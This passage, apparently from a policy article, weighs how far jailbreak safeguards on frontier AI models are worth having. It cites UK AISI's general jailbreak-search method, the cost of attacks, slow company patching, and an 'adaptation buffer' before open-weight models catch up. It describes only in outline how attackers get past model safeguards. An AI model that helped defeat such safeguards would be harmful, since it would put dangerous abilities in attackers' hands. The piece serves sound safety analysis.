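Patching works less well against a method that can generate new jailbreaks. UK AISI describes its attack as a general method rather than a single flaw that a company can fix. Someone who still had the tools could run the search again after a patch, perhaps for a few hundred dollars. Companies may also be slow to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own deadlines and don't guarantee that they will act. Patches also can't reach downloaded copies of open-weight models.

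### Whether buying time is worth it

UK AISI doesn't expect safeguards to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers forever, because developing a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper. It argues that strong safeguards on the best models can still create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but attackers can't yet easily use it. During that period, for example, companies could fix software flaws and governments could prepare new rules.

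The buffer that safeguards provide lasts only until attackers can get the same ability from a less protected model. In 2025, UK AISI cited data that put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap still holds, even perfect safeguards on a closed model would delay attackers by only about four to eight months. That could be long enough to fix many software flaws, but it is probably too short to develop and stockpile a new vaccine.

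The opposing view is that cost figures give false comfort. McKenzie and colleagues warn that time-limited red teaming could make a system look much more secure than it is. RAND makes a similar point about evidence from known attacks, because many of the national security experts it interviewed said most of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that relied on the $14,200 figure might therefore release a model that specialists could break within hours.

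This is a good reason not to treat a high attack cost as proof that a model is safe. It's a weaker argument against safeguards that only delay attackers, because a delay can be useful even if nobody knows exactly what the attack costs. Timm and colleagues consider the leading companies' current safeguards imperfect but much more robust than earlier versions. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave, a member of that team, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against people who want to use AI to cause as much harm as possible.

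Delaying attackers may also cost little. With classifiers as cheap to run as Anthropic's latest, even a few months' delay could justify the expense if defenders use the time well. The expense is much harder to justify when an equally capable competing model is poorly guarded, because attackers can use that model instead.
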